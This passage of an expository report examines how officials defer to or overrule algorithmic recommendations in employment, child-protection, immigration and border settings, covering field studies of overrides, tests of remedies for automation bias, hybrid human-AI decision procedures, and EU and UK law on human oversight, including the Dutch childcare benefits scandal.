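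Caseworkers had therefore redirected their effort according to forecasts that contained very little information. The jobseekers who got more meetings seem to have benefited, since they found work sooner and did not earn detectably less afterwards. The people the agency had wanted to help got no extra help. These caseworkers had largely refused to fill in the software's questionnaire until supervisors made it almost compulsory, so their initial resistance poorly predicted how the forecasts would affect them.

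### When caseworkers overrule the software

Overrides are difficult to judge from ordinary records because officials may overrule software mainly in unusual cases. This is less of a problem at Sweden's public employment service, where jobseekers book a time for a remote meeting without knowing which caseworker will take it, so each caseworker sees a similar mix of people. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, used this near-random assignment to study 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers in 2022. If jobseekers do worse with caseworkers who often overrule the software, the overrides are a likely cause.

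The software predicts whether someone will find work within six months without help. It then recommends that the person either search alone or receive a programme from the service, such as coaching or training. Caseworkers see the recommendation but not the underlying score. They overruled it in 13.5% of decisions, rejecting only 9% of recommendations to search alone but 54% of recommendations for a programme.

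On average, overruling the software made outcomes slightly worse. Rambjer estimates that the share of jobseekers in full-time work within six months was about 1.4 percentage points lower for a caseworker with the average override rate than for one who never overruled the software. Within 12 months, the difference was about half as large and could be due to chance. People on a programme may have less time to look for work, which could explain some of the early loss. But most of that loss came from which people the caseworkers sent to programmes, rather than how many they sent.

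Rambjer also tested whether caseworkers sent the people who most needed help to programmes. If they did, a high share of the people they left to search alone should have found work. Comparing caseworkers with the software is difficult because nobody knows how the people on programmes would have done alone. To estimate this, Rambjer took all the jobseekers above a given score and compared caseworkers who let different shares of them search alone. She then extended the trend to an imaginary caseworker who let all of them do so.

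The caseworkers did worse than the software on this test as well. When both left the same share of people to search alone, the proportion who found work was 1.3 percentage points lower among those the caseworkers chose. Only one caseworker in five outperformed the software, though about 71% did better than random selection.

Caseworkers sometimes had information that the software lacked. They had to give a reason when they overruled a recommendation for job-search assistance. Among jobseekers left to search alone because they already had some work or would soon start a job, the employment rate was about 24 percentage points above the estimated average for all jobseekers. It was seven points above average where the stated reason was good prospects, and 32 points below where the jobseeker had declined the programme. Some overrides applied eligibility rules, such as one that made company board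 members ineligible. An agency that treated every override as algorithm aversion would therefore be grouping together different kinds of decision.

The software recommended programmes for 16% of immigrants and 7% of people born in Sweden, a wider gap than Rambjer thinks their job prospects justified. After caseworkers overrode some of the recommendations, the shares were 15% and 13%. The overrides reduced employment among people born in Sweden and had no detectable effect on employment among immigrants, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the effects differed between the two groups.

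*Better Together?* (2025) reports better results from human review. In a field experiment with hundreds of American child-protection workers, their oversight of an algorithm made decisions more efficient and more equitable. One possible reason is that a child-protection worker can read a detailed new report, whereas the Swedish caseworkers had only a remote meeting to add to the software's data. The goals also differed, since software can predict well who will stay unemployed without identifying who would benefit from a programme.

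### Two offices with the same agreement rate

An agency that uses software to sort cases, as the UK's immigration authorities do, can easily count how often its officials agree with the recommendations. A high rate of agreement may mean that officials defer to the software, that the software is usually right, or that officials reach the same conclusions for good reasons of their own.

In Sweden, caseworkers and software agreed in 86.5% of decisions. The software recommended searching alone for about 91% of people, and caseworkers chose it for about 87%. Because that option was so common, they would have agreed about 80% of the time even if the caseworkers had picked the same number of people at random.

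Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 recommendations from the same software, and 60 of each office's recommendations are wrong. Each office overrules 50 of its 1,000 recommendations, so both agree with the software 95% of the time. Each decision has two options, so overruling a wrong recommendation produces the right answer.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the software | 95% | 95% |
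| Wrong recommendations overruled | 40 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| Right recommendations overruled | 10 of 940 | 47 of 940 |
| Correct final decisions | 97.0% | 89.6% |

The software alone would have been right 94% of the time, so staff in Office A improve accuracy and staff in Office B reduce it. Office B's staff overrule 5% of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the right ones, as they would if they chose cases at random. Office A's staff are about 63 times as likely to overrule a wrong recommendation as a right one. An office with this agreement rate could catch anywhere from none to 50 of the 60 errors.

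An agency also shouldn't simply try to lower the agreement rate. Officials who never made a mistake would agree with this software 94% of the time. Office B could reach 94% by overruling ten more recommendations at random, but that would probably make its decisions worse.

Comparing groups of staff also leaves it unclear whether officials defer to risk scores. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) reports that at a child-abuse hotline, the decisions of less experienced workers matched the scores more closely than those of workers who had made such decisions before the hotline adopted the tool. The newer workers may have deferred to the tool. They may also have learned the job with the score in front of them and come to look for the same warning signs, or the senior workers may have ignored good advice.

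### Data that could separate deference from agreement

To tell whether an official deferred to a recommendation, the most helpful evidence would be a record of what they thought before seeing it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) describes an experiment that used such a record to compare cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public. The researchers counted automation bias only when someone switched from their first answer to incorrect advice that contradicted it, which excluded people who would have made the same mistake without the advice. The rate was 9.0% for the public and 3.9% for the cadets.

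An agency would also need to count switches to correct advice, because someone who never changed her mind would do perfectly on this measure alone. Douglas County would only need to record each team's provisional decision before anyone opened the risk score.

Withholding the recommendation in randomly chosen cases, as in Fribourg, shows whether it influences officials, even if nobody records what they thought before seeing it. This can also reveal side effects that an agreement rate would miss, such as the extra meetings for people with good prospects. An agency might be reluctant to withhold a warning about a child or a traveller, but it could do so while introducing a system that it cannot yet offer to everyone.

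To know whether the influence is harmful, the agency also has to find out when the software was wrong. Chouldechova (2022) and her co-authors studied a glitch that had shown staff at a child-abuse hotline incorrect risk scores. Decisions had moved closer to the software's assessments after the tool was introduced, but workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score they saw was wrong. Workers who never looked at the scores would also disagree more often with the wrong ones, so the second finding alone doesn't show how workers used them. Together, the two findings suggest that workers used the scores without following them blindly.

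Records should also include workload. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), an earlier paper on the glitch, cites research suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks may increase over-reliance. The Douglas County teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report and discussed it as a group. An officer working alone through a queue of reports might have deferred to the scores more.

Most agencies cannot count on a revealing glitch, and their ordinary records contain only some of the errors. A border agency may discover that a traveller it searched was innocent, but it seldom learns about a smuggler it let through. To find such errors, it would need to check a random sample of travellers, including some whom both the software and the officer had cleared. If officers had also recorded their first impressions, the agency could look for the kind of case Snow did not find, in which an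 officer was suspicious, saw a reassuring score and let the person go.

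## Tests of ways to reduce over-reliance

If officials record an opinion before they see a score, their agency can tell whether the score changed it. Forming an opinion first might also make them less likely to follow a wrong score. Researchers have tested this and several other remedies for over-reliance. None of the tests described here used an avatar interviewer, so they show only how people treat a recommendation. Earlier tests with officials found that explanations and self-affirmation had little effect on trust or accuracy. Most evidence on the other remedies comes from students, online volunteers, pilots and doctors.

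### Having to justify a decision

People who expect to justify a decision tend to take in more information and question their first impression. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) cites a review which found that this effect is strongest when people know before deciding that they will have to explain themselves, but do not know to whom. Someone who knows what her supervisor wants to hear can aim for that instead of thinking harder.

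In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability reduces errors among people using an automated aid. According to Wilkins, accountability reduced both kinds of automation error: missing what the aid failed to report and following its wrong directives. However, the experimenter was present as an authority figure, and nobody knows how long such effects last.

The evidence from professional pilots is less clear. In the simulated flights in *Automation bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues), making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports that students and pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. Careful people may just feel more accountable, so this does not show that an agency could make its officials more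 careful by holding them accountable. Pilots may already feel so responsible that an experimenter can add little, and the same could be true of border officers.

Accountability might help most when the aid is unreliable. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a simulated combat task in which 52 students had an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but not if the experimenters had made them accountable. However, the experiment may have been too small to detect a remaining difference.

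What people are held accountable for probably also matters. The Swiss caseworkers in Fribourg were held accountable for how quickly jobseekers found work, and they gave extra attention to people who were forecast to be unemployed only briefly. An agency might do better to ask officers how they checked a flag than to judge them by results.

Busuioc and Alon-Barkat's *Can accountability moderate decision-makers’ biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?* tests whether accountability reduces selective adherence. They repeated their school-board experiment and randomly told some participants in advance that they would be accountable. Their conference abstract gives no results. In their earlier study, the rate at which citizens followed the low score varied by less than four percentage points with the teacher's name. A new experiment would need about 8,000 participants, several times as many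 as the earlier ones had, to have an 80% chance of detecting that accountability had closed a gap that small.

### Warnings, prompts and a first answer

Telling people to be careful is easier than holding them to account. In the flight simulation with one- and two-person crews, Skitka gave 144 students one of three kinds of training. Some learned that they could check the aid's directives against their instruments, and others learned that they had to. A third group also learned about the two kinds of automation error and how to avoid them. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" with every directive.

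Students followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong directives after the standard training, 3.31 when told that they must check, and 2.59 when told about the errors. Only the students told about the errors followed clearly fewer than those given the standard training, and they still followed 43% of the wrong directives. The "Verify" prompt had no detectable effect.

Nothing the researchers tried reduced the number of events students missed when the aid was silent. A trained person can question a wrong directive, but she has no prompt to look when the aid is silent. Similar training might make a border officer more sceptical of an orange answer without making her look harder at a traveller whose answers are all green.

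A stronger measure is to withhold the advice until the person has answered. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two other ways to make people reflect: delaying the advice and showing it only on request. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing people the advice and an explanation. But participants rated the most effective designs lowest, so staff might resist them.

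People who have already made up their minds may also reject good advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ten datasets on tasks ranging from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting fake hotel reviews. When the AI disagreed with people's own judgement, they adopted its answer in an estimated 34% of cases where it was right and 20% where it was wrong. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they rejected about two-thirds of the useful corrections. The child-protection teams in Douglas County also decided first and seldom changed their minds.

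Asking people to judge before they see the AI's advice also takes time. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people spent about 48 seconds on a statement without AI advice and 45 seconds with it. Requiring an unaided answer first would lose those few seconds and add the time needed to reconsider after seeing the advice.

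### Explanations

An explanation can help people tell good advice from bad if they can check it. An officer who reads that the system flagged a traveller because two dates conflict can check the dates. If the explanation is "unusual voice pattern", she has nothing to check, and the explanation may only make the flag more convincing. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

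Berger and colleagues examined 16 versions of AI assistance with explanations or accuracy information, covering more than 50,000 decisions. They found no clear overall improvement in people's ability to tell right advice from wrong. Dermatologists diagnosing skin cancer were no more accurate with explained advice than with advice alone. An agency therefore cannot assume that explanations will help its staff judge advice better, and would need to test them on cases where the system is wrong.

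### Learning what a confidence figure means

A confidence figure can help people decide which advice to check. It is easiest to use when it is calibrated, meaning that advice given with 80% confidence is right 80% of the time. Many AI systems are overconfident, so it matters whether people can learn to correct for this.

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this with 200 people. Participants watched coloured dots for one second and saw an AI's answer about which colour was more common, along with a confidence figure. They then judged whether the answer was right. There were equal numbers of dots in each colour, so the confidence figure was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time, and participants got feedback after each of the 50 trials.

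| AI's stated confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that high confidence meant a likely error | 42% | 69% |

People quickly learned to correct for overconfidence. They accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers at first and 19% by the end. Reversed confidence was much harder to correct for, and 44% of participants in that condition failed to learn the pattern, compared with less than 15% in each of the other conditions.

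Li and Steyvers describe this learning with an equation:

log odds that the AI is right, as the person sees it = *b* + *w* × log odds implied by its stated confidence

Here *b* is a person's general trust in the AI and *w* is how strongly they respond to its stated confidence. Someone who takes the stated confidence at face value has *b* = 0 and *w* = 1. With the overconfident AI, *b* fell and *w* rose, so people came to distrust moderate confidence but still accepted very high confidence. Those who failed to learn the reversed pattern ended with *w* close to zero, so they had stopped using the stated confidence rather than still being misled by it.

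This learning depended on immediate feedback, which border officers rarely get. An agency could let them practise on old cases with known outcomes, but nobody has shown that the learning would last beyond one short session. The participants also had no evidence of their own to weigh against the AI's.

### Keeping the judgements independent

Another approach combines human and machine judgements without asking anyone to weigh the machine's advice. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose that a person and an AI first judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; if not, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides.

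If each person is right with probability *h*, the machine is right with probability *m*, and their errors are independent, the final answer is right with probability:

*hm* + *h*²(1 − *m*) + (1 − *h*)*mh*

The first term covers cases where the first person and the machine are both right. The other two terms cover cases where only one of them is right and the second person agrees with that one. If the people and the machine are each right 75% of the time, the total is 0.563 + 0.141 + 0.141, or about 84%. The procedure needs an average of 1.375 people per case. A majority vote among people, with a third person called only to break ties, would be equally accurate but would need an average of 2.375 people.

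If the first person always copies the machine, the two never disagree, so nobody calls the second person and accuracy stays at 75%. If she copies it in half of cases, accuracy is about 80% and the share of cases needing a tiebreak falls from 37.5% to about 19%. A manager might welcome the fall in disagreements, although it would mean the safeguard was failing.

People can also make the same mistakes as a machine without copying it. Suppose the people and the machine all get the same fifth of cases wrong, and their errors on the rest are independent. If each is still right in 75% of cases overall, the procedure is right in only 79%.

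Correlated errors limited the gains in real data too. Berger and colleagues applied the procedure to existing judgements from six datasets, including skin cancer diagnoses, deepfake videos and predictions of rearrest. The procedure was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than the human majority vote and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. But it was less accurate than the machine alone in all six datasets, as the team's model predicted from how often people and machines agreed.

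The same team then compared the procedure with giving one person the AI's advice. Across the ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice*, the procedure was on average 4.5 percentage points more accurate. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, so part of the improvement came from extra human work.

Yet people ended up with the AI's wrong answers more often under this procedure. When the first person and the AI disagreed, the outcomes were:

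| | Advised person ends with the right answer | Second person gives the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (21% of all cases) | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong (13% of all cases) | 80% | 47% |

On these figures, the procedure gains about 7.8 correct answers per 100 cases where the AI was right and loses about 4.3 per 100 where it was wrong. The procedure therefore improves accuracy mainly by making people more willing to accept good advice. This matters to an agency mainly concerned about over-reliance, especially if its system is often wrong when it disagrees with staff.

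The procedure also depends on people being able to do the task unaided. In the hotel-review data, people spotted fake reviews only 51% of the time, while the AI was right 87% of the time. The formula gives about 69% for the combination, far below the AI alone. People who saw the AI's verdict beside a random pattern of highlighting did about as well as the procedure, presumably because they followed an accurate program rather than understood it. If officers detect lies from demeanour little better than chance, a second officer would be a poor tiebreaker unless she had better evidence, such as the documents.

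Even with capable officers, overall accuracy can be misleading when lying is rare. The next table applies the 75% example to 100,000 travellers, of whom 100 are lying.

| Who must suspect the traveller | Liars caught | Truthful travellers suspected | Share of suspects who are lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 75 | 24,975 | 0.3% |
| Both the machine and one officer | 56 | 6,244 | 0.9% |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 84 | 15,609 | 0.5% |

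The tree catches the most liars, but it also puts more than twice as many truthful travellers under suspicion as a rule that requires the machine and one officer to agree. An agency can change this balance by adjusting how readily the machine flags people. If the machine never flags anyone, both officers must suspect a traveller, and if it flags everyone, one officer's suspicion is enough.

The tests combined judgements that people had already made separately, so they cannot show how a second officer would behave if she knew that a colleague and the machine had disagreed. The first officer would also have to interview every traveller, so agencies would lose much of the time they hope an avatar will save.

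### Choosing which cases need a person

An agency could instead let an AI decide some cases and leave the rest to people, and Agarwal and colleagues offer a way to choose which. Suppose a calibrated AI gives a statement a probability *x* of being true. Following the AI is then right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. An experiment can measure *V*(*x*), the share of people who judge correctly when they see that probability. The AI should decide the cases where its chance of being right exceeds *V*(*x*), and people should decide the others.

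The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the system presents it or which cases it sends them. If so, one experiment is enough to predict the results of many designs, including ones that give people only a rough signal.

In the first stage, 1,501 people in the United States each judged 30 statements from Wikipedia, shown with the AI's probability that each was true. They could search the web and earned a bonus for correct answers. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so their judgement improved on the AI's. When the probability was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow the AI.

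The researchers used these results to predict the accuracy of five designs, then tested the designs on new participants. The predicted accuracy for full assistance is the accuracy in the first stage.

| Design | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People judge every statement unaided | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People see the AI's exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People see one of three probability levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
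| AI decides confident cases, people judge the rest unaided | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people judge the rest with its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

Three levels of advice were enough, which is encouraging for simple displays like the coloured answers at Nogales, provided that each level reflects a known probability. Once the AI had decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability for the others raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Leaving those cases to unaided people also cut the average human time per statement from about 45 seconds with full assistance to 16. An agency might therefore avoid over-reliance on the difficult cases by withholding the AI's advice on them, with almost no loss of accuracy.

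The participants' main problem was overconfidence in their own information. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting it would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their underuse of the AI's information would have added only 0.1 points. Radiologists in earlier research showed the opposite pattern. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, so training that helps volunteers might not help officials.

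The best division of work also changes as AI improves. The experiment used GPT-4o, which was right 73.3% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, was right 86.4% of the time with web search. The method would still have people judge about 14% of statements, but it predicts that this would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. Having people review every statement while seeing the AI's probability would lower accuracy to 83.0%. These predictions assume that people would respond to the newer model's figures as participants responded to GPT-4o's in 2024.

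Border decisions would need a different goal from maximum accuracy. If only one traveller in 1,000 lies, a machine set to maximise accuracy would clear everyone. The method can handle other goals, but the agency would first have to decide how many needless searches it would accept to catch one smuggler. It would also need to know how often travellers with each score were lying. The law may not allow the agency to remove the human decision.

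## Law and case reports on who answers for the decision

A border guard who turns a traveller away must answer for the refusal, even if an avatar asked every question and a program rated every answer. EU border law lets guards refuse entry only in a reasoned decision, on listed grounds such as a missing visa or too little money for the stay, and the traveller can appeal. A deception score is not one of those grounds, so the guard may use it to decide what to ask but needs a listed ground to refuse entry.

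The official has much less control over what leads up to her decision. Other people wrote the questions, chose the score at which an answer counts as deceptive and decided how many travellers she would see in an hour. Most of the law and all of the cases below concern how officials treat a recommendation. Only the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI directly concerns the person being questioned.

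### The official as scapegoat, the machine as excuse

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame, even if they had little control. This protects the system and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the Air France jet that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots stalled the plane. Much of the press coverage focused on the pilots' mistakes, although reliable automation had left them with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude.

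The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in 1996 that people can use the computer as a scapegoat. An officer who detains an honest traveller can tell him, and perhaps herself, that the system flagged him.

The two dangers may push an officer in the same direction. If she clears a flagged traveller who turns out to be a smuggler, the file will show that she ignored a warning, whereas searching an honest traveller who was flagged only means that she followed procedure. With a 75% accurate detector and one liar in 1,000 travellers, clearing a flagged traveller would be right about 99.7% of the time, but an officer who fears blame has reason to think mostly about the other 0.3%. This is an argument from incentives, not a finding about border officers, though it is more plausible if fear of blame was what led Swiss caseworkers to give extra help to jobseekers who were forecast to be unemployed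 only briefly.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its strictest duties short of a ban on developers and users of "high-risk" systems. These systems include polygraphs and similar tools that public authorities use in migration, asylum and border control. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of a system that analyses a traveller's words and behaviour while an officer interviews him, and shows the officer a credibility indicator. A kiosk like the one at Nogales, which rated voices for an officer to use later, would very probably count as high-risk too.

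Such a tool stays on the list even when an agency leaves the final decision to a person. The Commission explains in the draft that the output may still sway the official through over-reliance and automation bias. Being on the list does not make a tool lawful, because the list covers these tools only where other EU or national law permits them. The Commission considers that border lie detectors are not banned as such, unless someone designs or uses them to distort vulnerable people's behaviour in a significantly harmful way. The question of such distortion might arise with an avatar that grew sterner with a frightened asylum seeker, but would hardly arise with a silent voice sensor.

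*Article 14*, an official online version of that part of the Act from the European Commission, sets out the duty of human oversight. Providers, the companies or public bodies that develop a system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on it. The legislators called this tendency automation bias, the only cognitive bias they named in the Act.

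Had Article 14 applied at Nogales, the provider would have had to make the confusing display easier to interpret, which would have helped. Awareness of automation errors is a weaker remedy. Skitka's training about them prevented only some of her students' mistakes, so a provider could add a warning and a training video without changing much.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, by Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can improve a screen, but the agency decides how long the queue is and whether the officer sees the score before or after she forms an opinion. The Act also requires agencies to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. A regulator could read "support" to include enough time, although the word is vague enough for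 agencies to disagree.

The Act also contains a two-person rule, but it does not cover lie detectors. When software identifies someone from a distance, for instance by matching a face in a crowd, nobody may act on the match until two competent people have confirmed it separately. EU or national law can lift this rule at borders where it would be disproportionate. Legislators therefore gave the stronger safeguard to face matching, where an official can compare two pictures, rather than to lie detection, where an official has only a deception score and nothing comparable to look at.

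### Telling travellers what they are talking to

Since August 2026, providers have had to design AI systems that talk directly to people so that people learn at the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists avatars as an example of such systems. The use of AI is probably obvious at a kiosk, but it may be less so to a traveller at home who talks by webcam to a lifelike face run by a language model.

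The duty covers only systems built for a genuine two-way exchange, and the Commission excludes those that merely collect data or give automated responses. The Nogales kiosk followed a script, so its provider could argue that the duty did not apply. A border agency might also try to invoke the exemption for systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime.

Agencies have a separate duty to tell people when they use emotion recognition, which the Act defines to include inferring someone's intentions from biometric data such as the face or voice. According to the Commission, agencies need not explain the system's purpose. A traveller could therefore be told that software is analysing his expressions but not that it is meant to detect lies. The exemptions for fighting crime also apply to this duty, in a slightly different form.

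After a laboratory study, Ströfer and colleagues suggested telling interviewees that a human controls the avatar, because liars seemed less aroused when they thought a computer did. Under these rules, an EU agency with an automatic avatar could not do this unless an exemption applied. If the finding holds, telling travellers that a computer controls the avatar would weaken the signals that the sensors measure. The agency would have to accept that loss, since the traveller's right to know does not depend on whether the detector still works.

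### When a score counts as the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, sets an older limit. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and laws that authorise such decisions with suitable safeguards. A similar rule in a separate directive applies when police process data to prevent or investigate crime.

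Because the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an organisation may be tempted to have an employee sign whatever the software recommends. European data-protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines they endorsed in 2018. Under these guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and the organisation cannot escape the rule by fabricating human involvement.

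In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave them a poor score. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, but SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that the lender made the decisions. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time.

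The judges wanted to close a gap in protection. If the decision were the lender's refusal alone, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the lender, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. A traveller faces a similar problem when the guard cannot explain the score and the developer says that the guard decides.

If the same reasoning applies at a border, producing a score might count as the decision if guards nearly always follow it, but would not if they ignore it, as the Hungarian officer did with the journalist's score of 48. If it did count, the agency would need a law that authorised such decisions and provided safeguards. An agency would therefore have to know how heavily its staff rely on the score, which an agreement rate cannot show. The ruling may not fully apply at borders, because it concerned a score that one company passed to another, and courts might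 not regard a few extra questions at a crossing as a significant effect.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

The oversight duty for border lie detectors does not apply yet. In July 2026, the EU legislature postponed it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The table combines that regulation, the older data-protection rule and the dates in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

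| Duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Limit on solely automated decisions | Applies since May 2018 |
| Measures to develop staff's understanding of AI | Applies since February 2025, relaxed in July 2026 |
| Telling people about an AI or emotion recognition | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| Human oversight of polygraph-like tools | Postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| The same oversight duty for tools that public authorities already use by then | Due by 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |

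An EU border agency that introduced a lie-detecting avatar today would have to comply with data-protection law and, unless exempt, tell travellers about the AI. It would not have to comply with Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, until August 2030, provided it did not significantly change the design. This gives agencies some reason to introduce systems before December 2027 and then avoid improving them.

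The amended text relaxes the training duty. Providers and agencies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A short course might satisfy the new duty even if some officers remained as confused as those at Nogales.

### Breyer's attempt to see the iBorderCtrl files

Outside researchers cannot tell what iBorderCtrl's designers expected guards to do with a score, because most of the relevant documents are secret. In 2018 Patrick Breyer, a German politician who entered the European Parliament the following year, asked for the project's files. The Research Executive Agency, which managed the EU grant, withheld many of them to protect the participating companies' commercial interests, and he sued.

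Breyer won in part. In December 2021, the EU's General Court ruled that the agency should not have withheld passages that revealed nothing commercially sensitive, such as general discussion of the law and ethics of the technology, but that it could keep back information specific to the companies' products and methods. He appealed, arguing that the public interest in a publicly funded lie detector should prevail, but the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in September 2023.

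Breyer obtained and published about 45 documents, which AlgorithmWatch describes as very partially released. The agency blacked out passages on automated decision-making, staff training, proposed risk thresholds and the ethical implications of false positives. These passages were the most likely to show how far a guard could depart from a score and what would happen to someone the system wrongly flagged. AlgorithmWatch later repeated his request word for word and got parts of seven project documents, again heavily redacted.

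According to one of those documents, industry partners were the main developers and hoped to turn the results into products one day. The Commission told Reuters in 2021 that it did not expect the project to deliver ready-made technology. Both statements can be true, but commercial secrecy is easier to justify for a future product than for publicly funded research into whether lie detection works.

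The redactions don't prove that the hidden passages are damaging. The judges decided only who could read the files, so Breyer's case did not settle whether a border agency may lawfully use the detector or who would answer for its mistakes.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance, and the tax authority checks their claims afterwards. From 2013, it used a model trained on past applications, marked correct or incorrect, to give new ones a risk score. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, but Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that they received no information about why an application had scored highly, so they could not tell whether the applicant's income or nationality had raised the score.

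Officials then stopped payments while they investigated. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, officials could demand back the entire year's benefit, so a small gap in the paperwork could leave parents owing many thousands of euros. Officials also decided that some parents had acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from ordinary repayment plans. The highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing rule on repaying the benefit until 2019.

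Institutions took the public blame in this case, so the front-line officials did not become a moral crumple zone. In December 2020, after tens of thousands of parents had been harmed, a parliamentary committee found that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice". It criticised ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the next month. The Dutch data-protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

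The scandal is only limited evidence that officials deferred to an algorithm. In one of its best-known episodes, a fraud team stopped the benefits of a few hundred families in 2014 because it suspected their childminding agency. Officials could therefore treat innocent parents as suspects without a risk score. Once an official opened a file, the all-or-nothing rule would have harmed almost any family with incomplete papers. The model probably affected which families were harmed, but the rule made the consequences so severe.

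Inquiries can establish that nationality was in the model and that reviewers did not know the reasons for a score, but not how many reviewers would have decided differently with that information or without the score. To find that out, an investigator would need to know how officials treated similar families whom the model had not selected. The Swiss employment agency could make such a comparison because it withheld some of its forecasts at random. A public inquiry must rely on the files an agency kept, which mostly concern people the agency had already decided to pursue.

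### Giving reasons only for disagreement

In the United Kingdom, the Home Office uses the Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool to recommend the next step in immigration cases. According to *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, by the campaign group Privacy International, the tool's recommendations inform decisions about matters such as detention and removal. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection and freedom of information, quotes the Home Office as telling it that staff accept or reject each recommendation, that there are no targets for either, and that IPIC "is not an automated decision-making tool".

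Home Office caseworkers must give an explanation when they reject a recommendation, but not when they accept one. Privacy International found this in material that the department disclosed after a year of requests and a complaint to the regulator. Caseworkers also have longer to revise a rejection than an acceptance. The group argues that these features encourage staff to accept recommendations, and in August 2025 it asked the ICO to stop the Home Office from using IPIC and a second tool.

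The argument is plausible, because a busy caseworker can save effort by agreeing. But a duty to explain disagreement does not always prevent it. Swedish caseworkers had to give a reason when they overruled a recommendation for job-search assistance, and they still overruled more than half of the recommendations for a programme. Asking caseworkers to explain rejections can also be justified, since their reasons can reveal faults in the tool. The disclosed rules show what caseworkers must write down, but not how often a caseworker accepted a recommendation that she would otherwise have questioned.

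A rule that requires officials to give reasons only when they reject a recommendation is more certain to damage accountability. Privacy International quotes lawyers for affected migrants as saying that officials sometimes accept IPIC's recommendations without giving reasons. The file then looks the same whether the caseworker spent an hour on the case or ten seconds, so neither a lawyer nor an auditor can check whether she exercised any judgement. Asking for a brief reason for accepting as well as rejecting would help if it had to refer to evidence in the file, although staff could still learn to write stock phrases.

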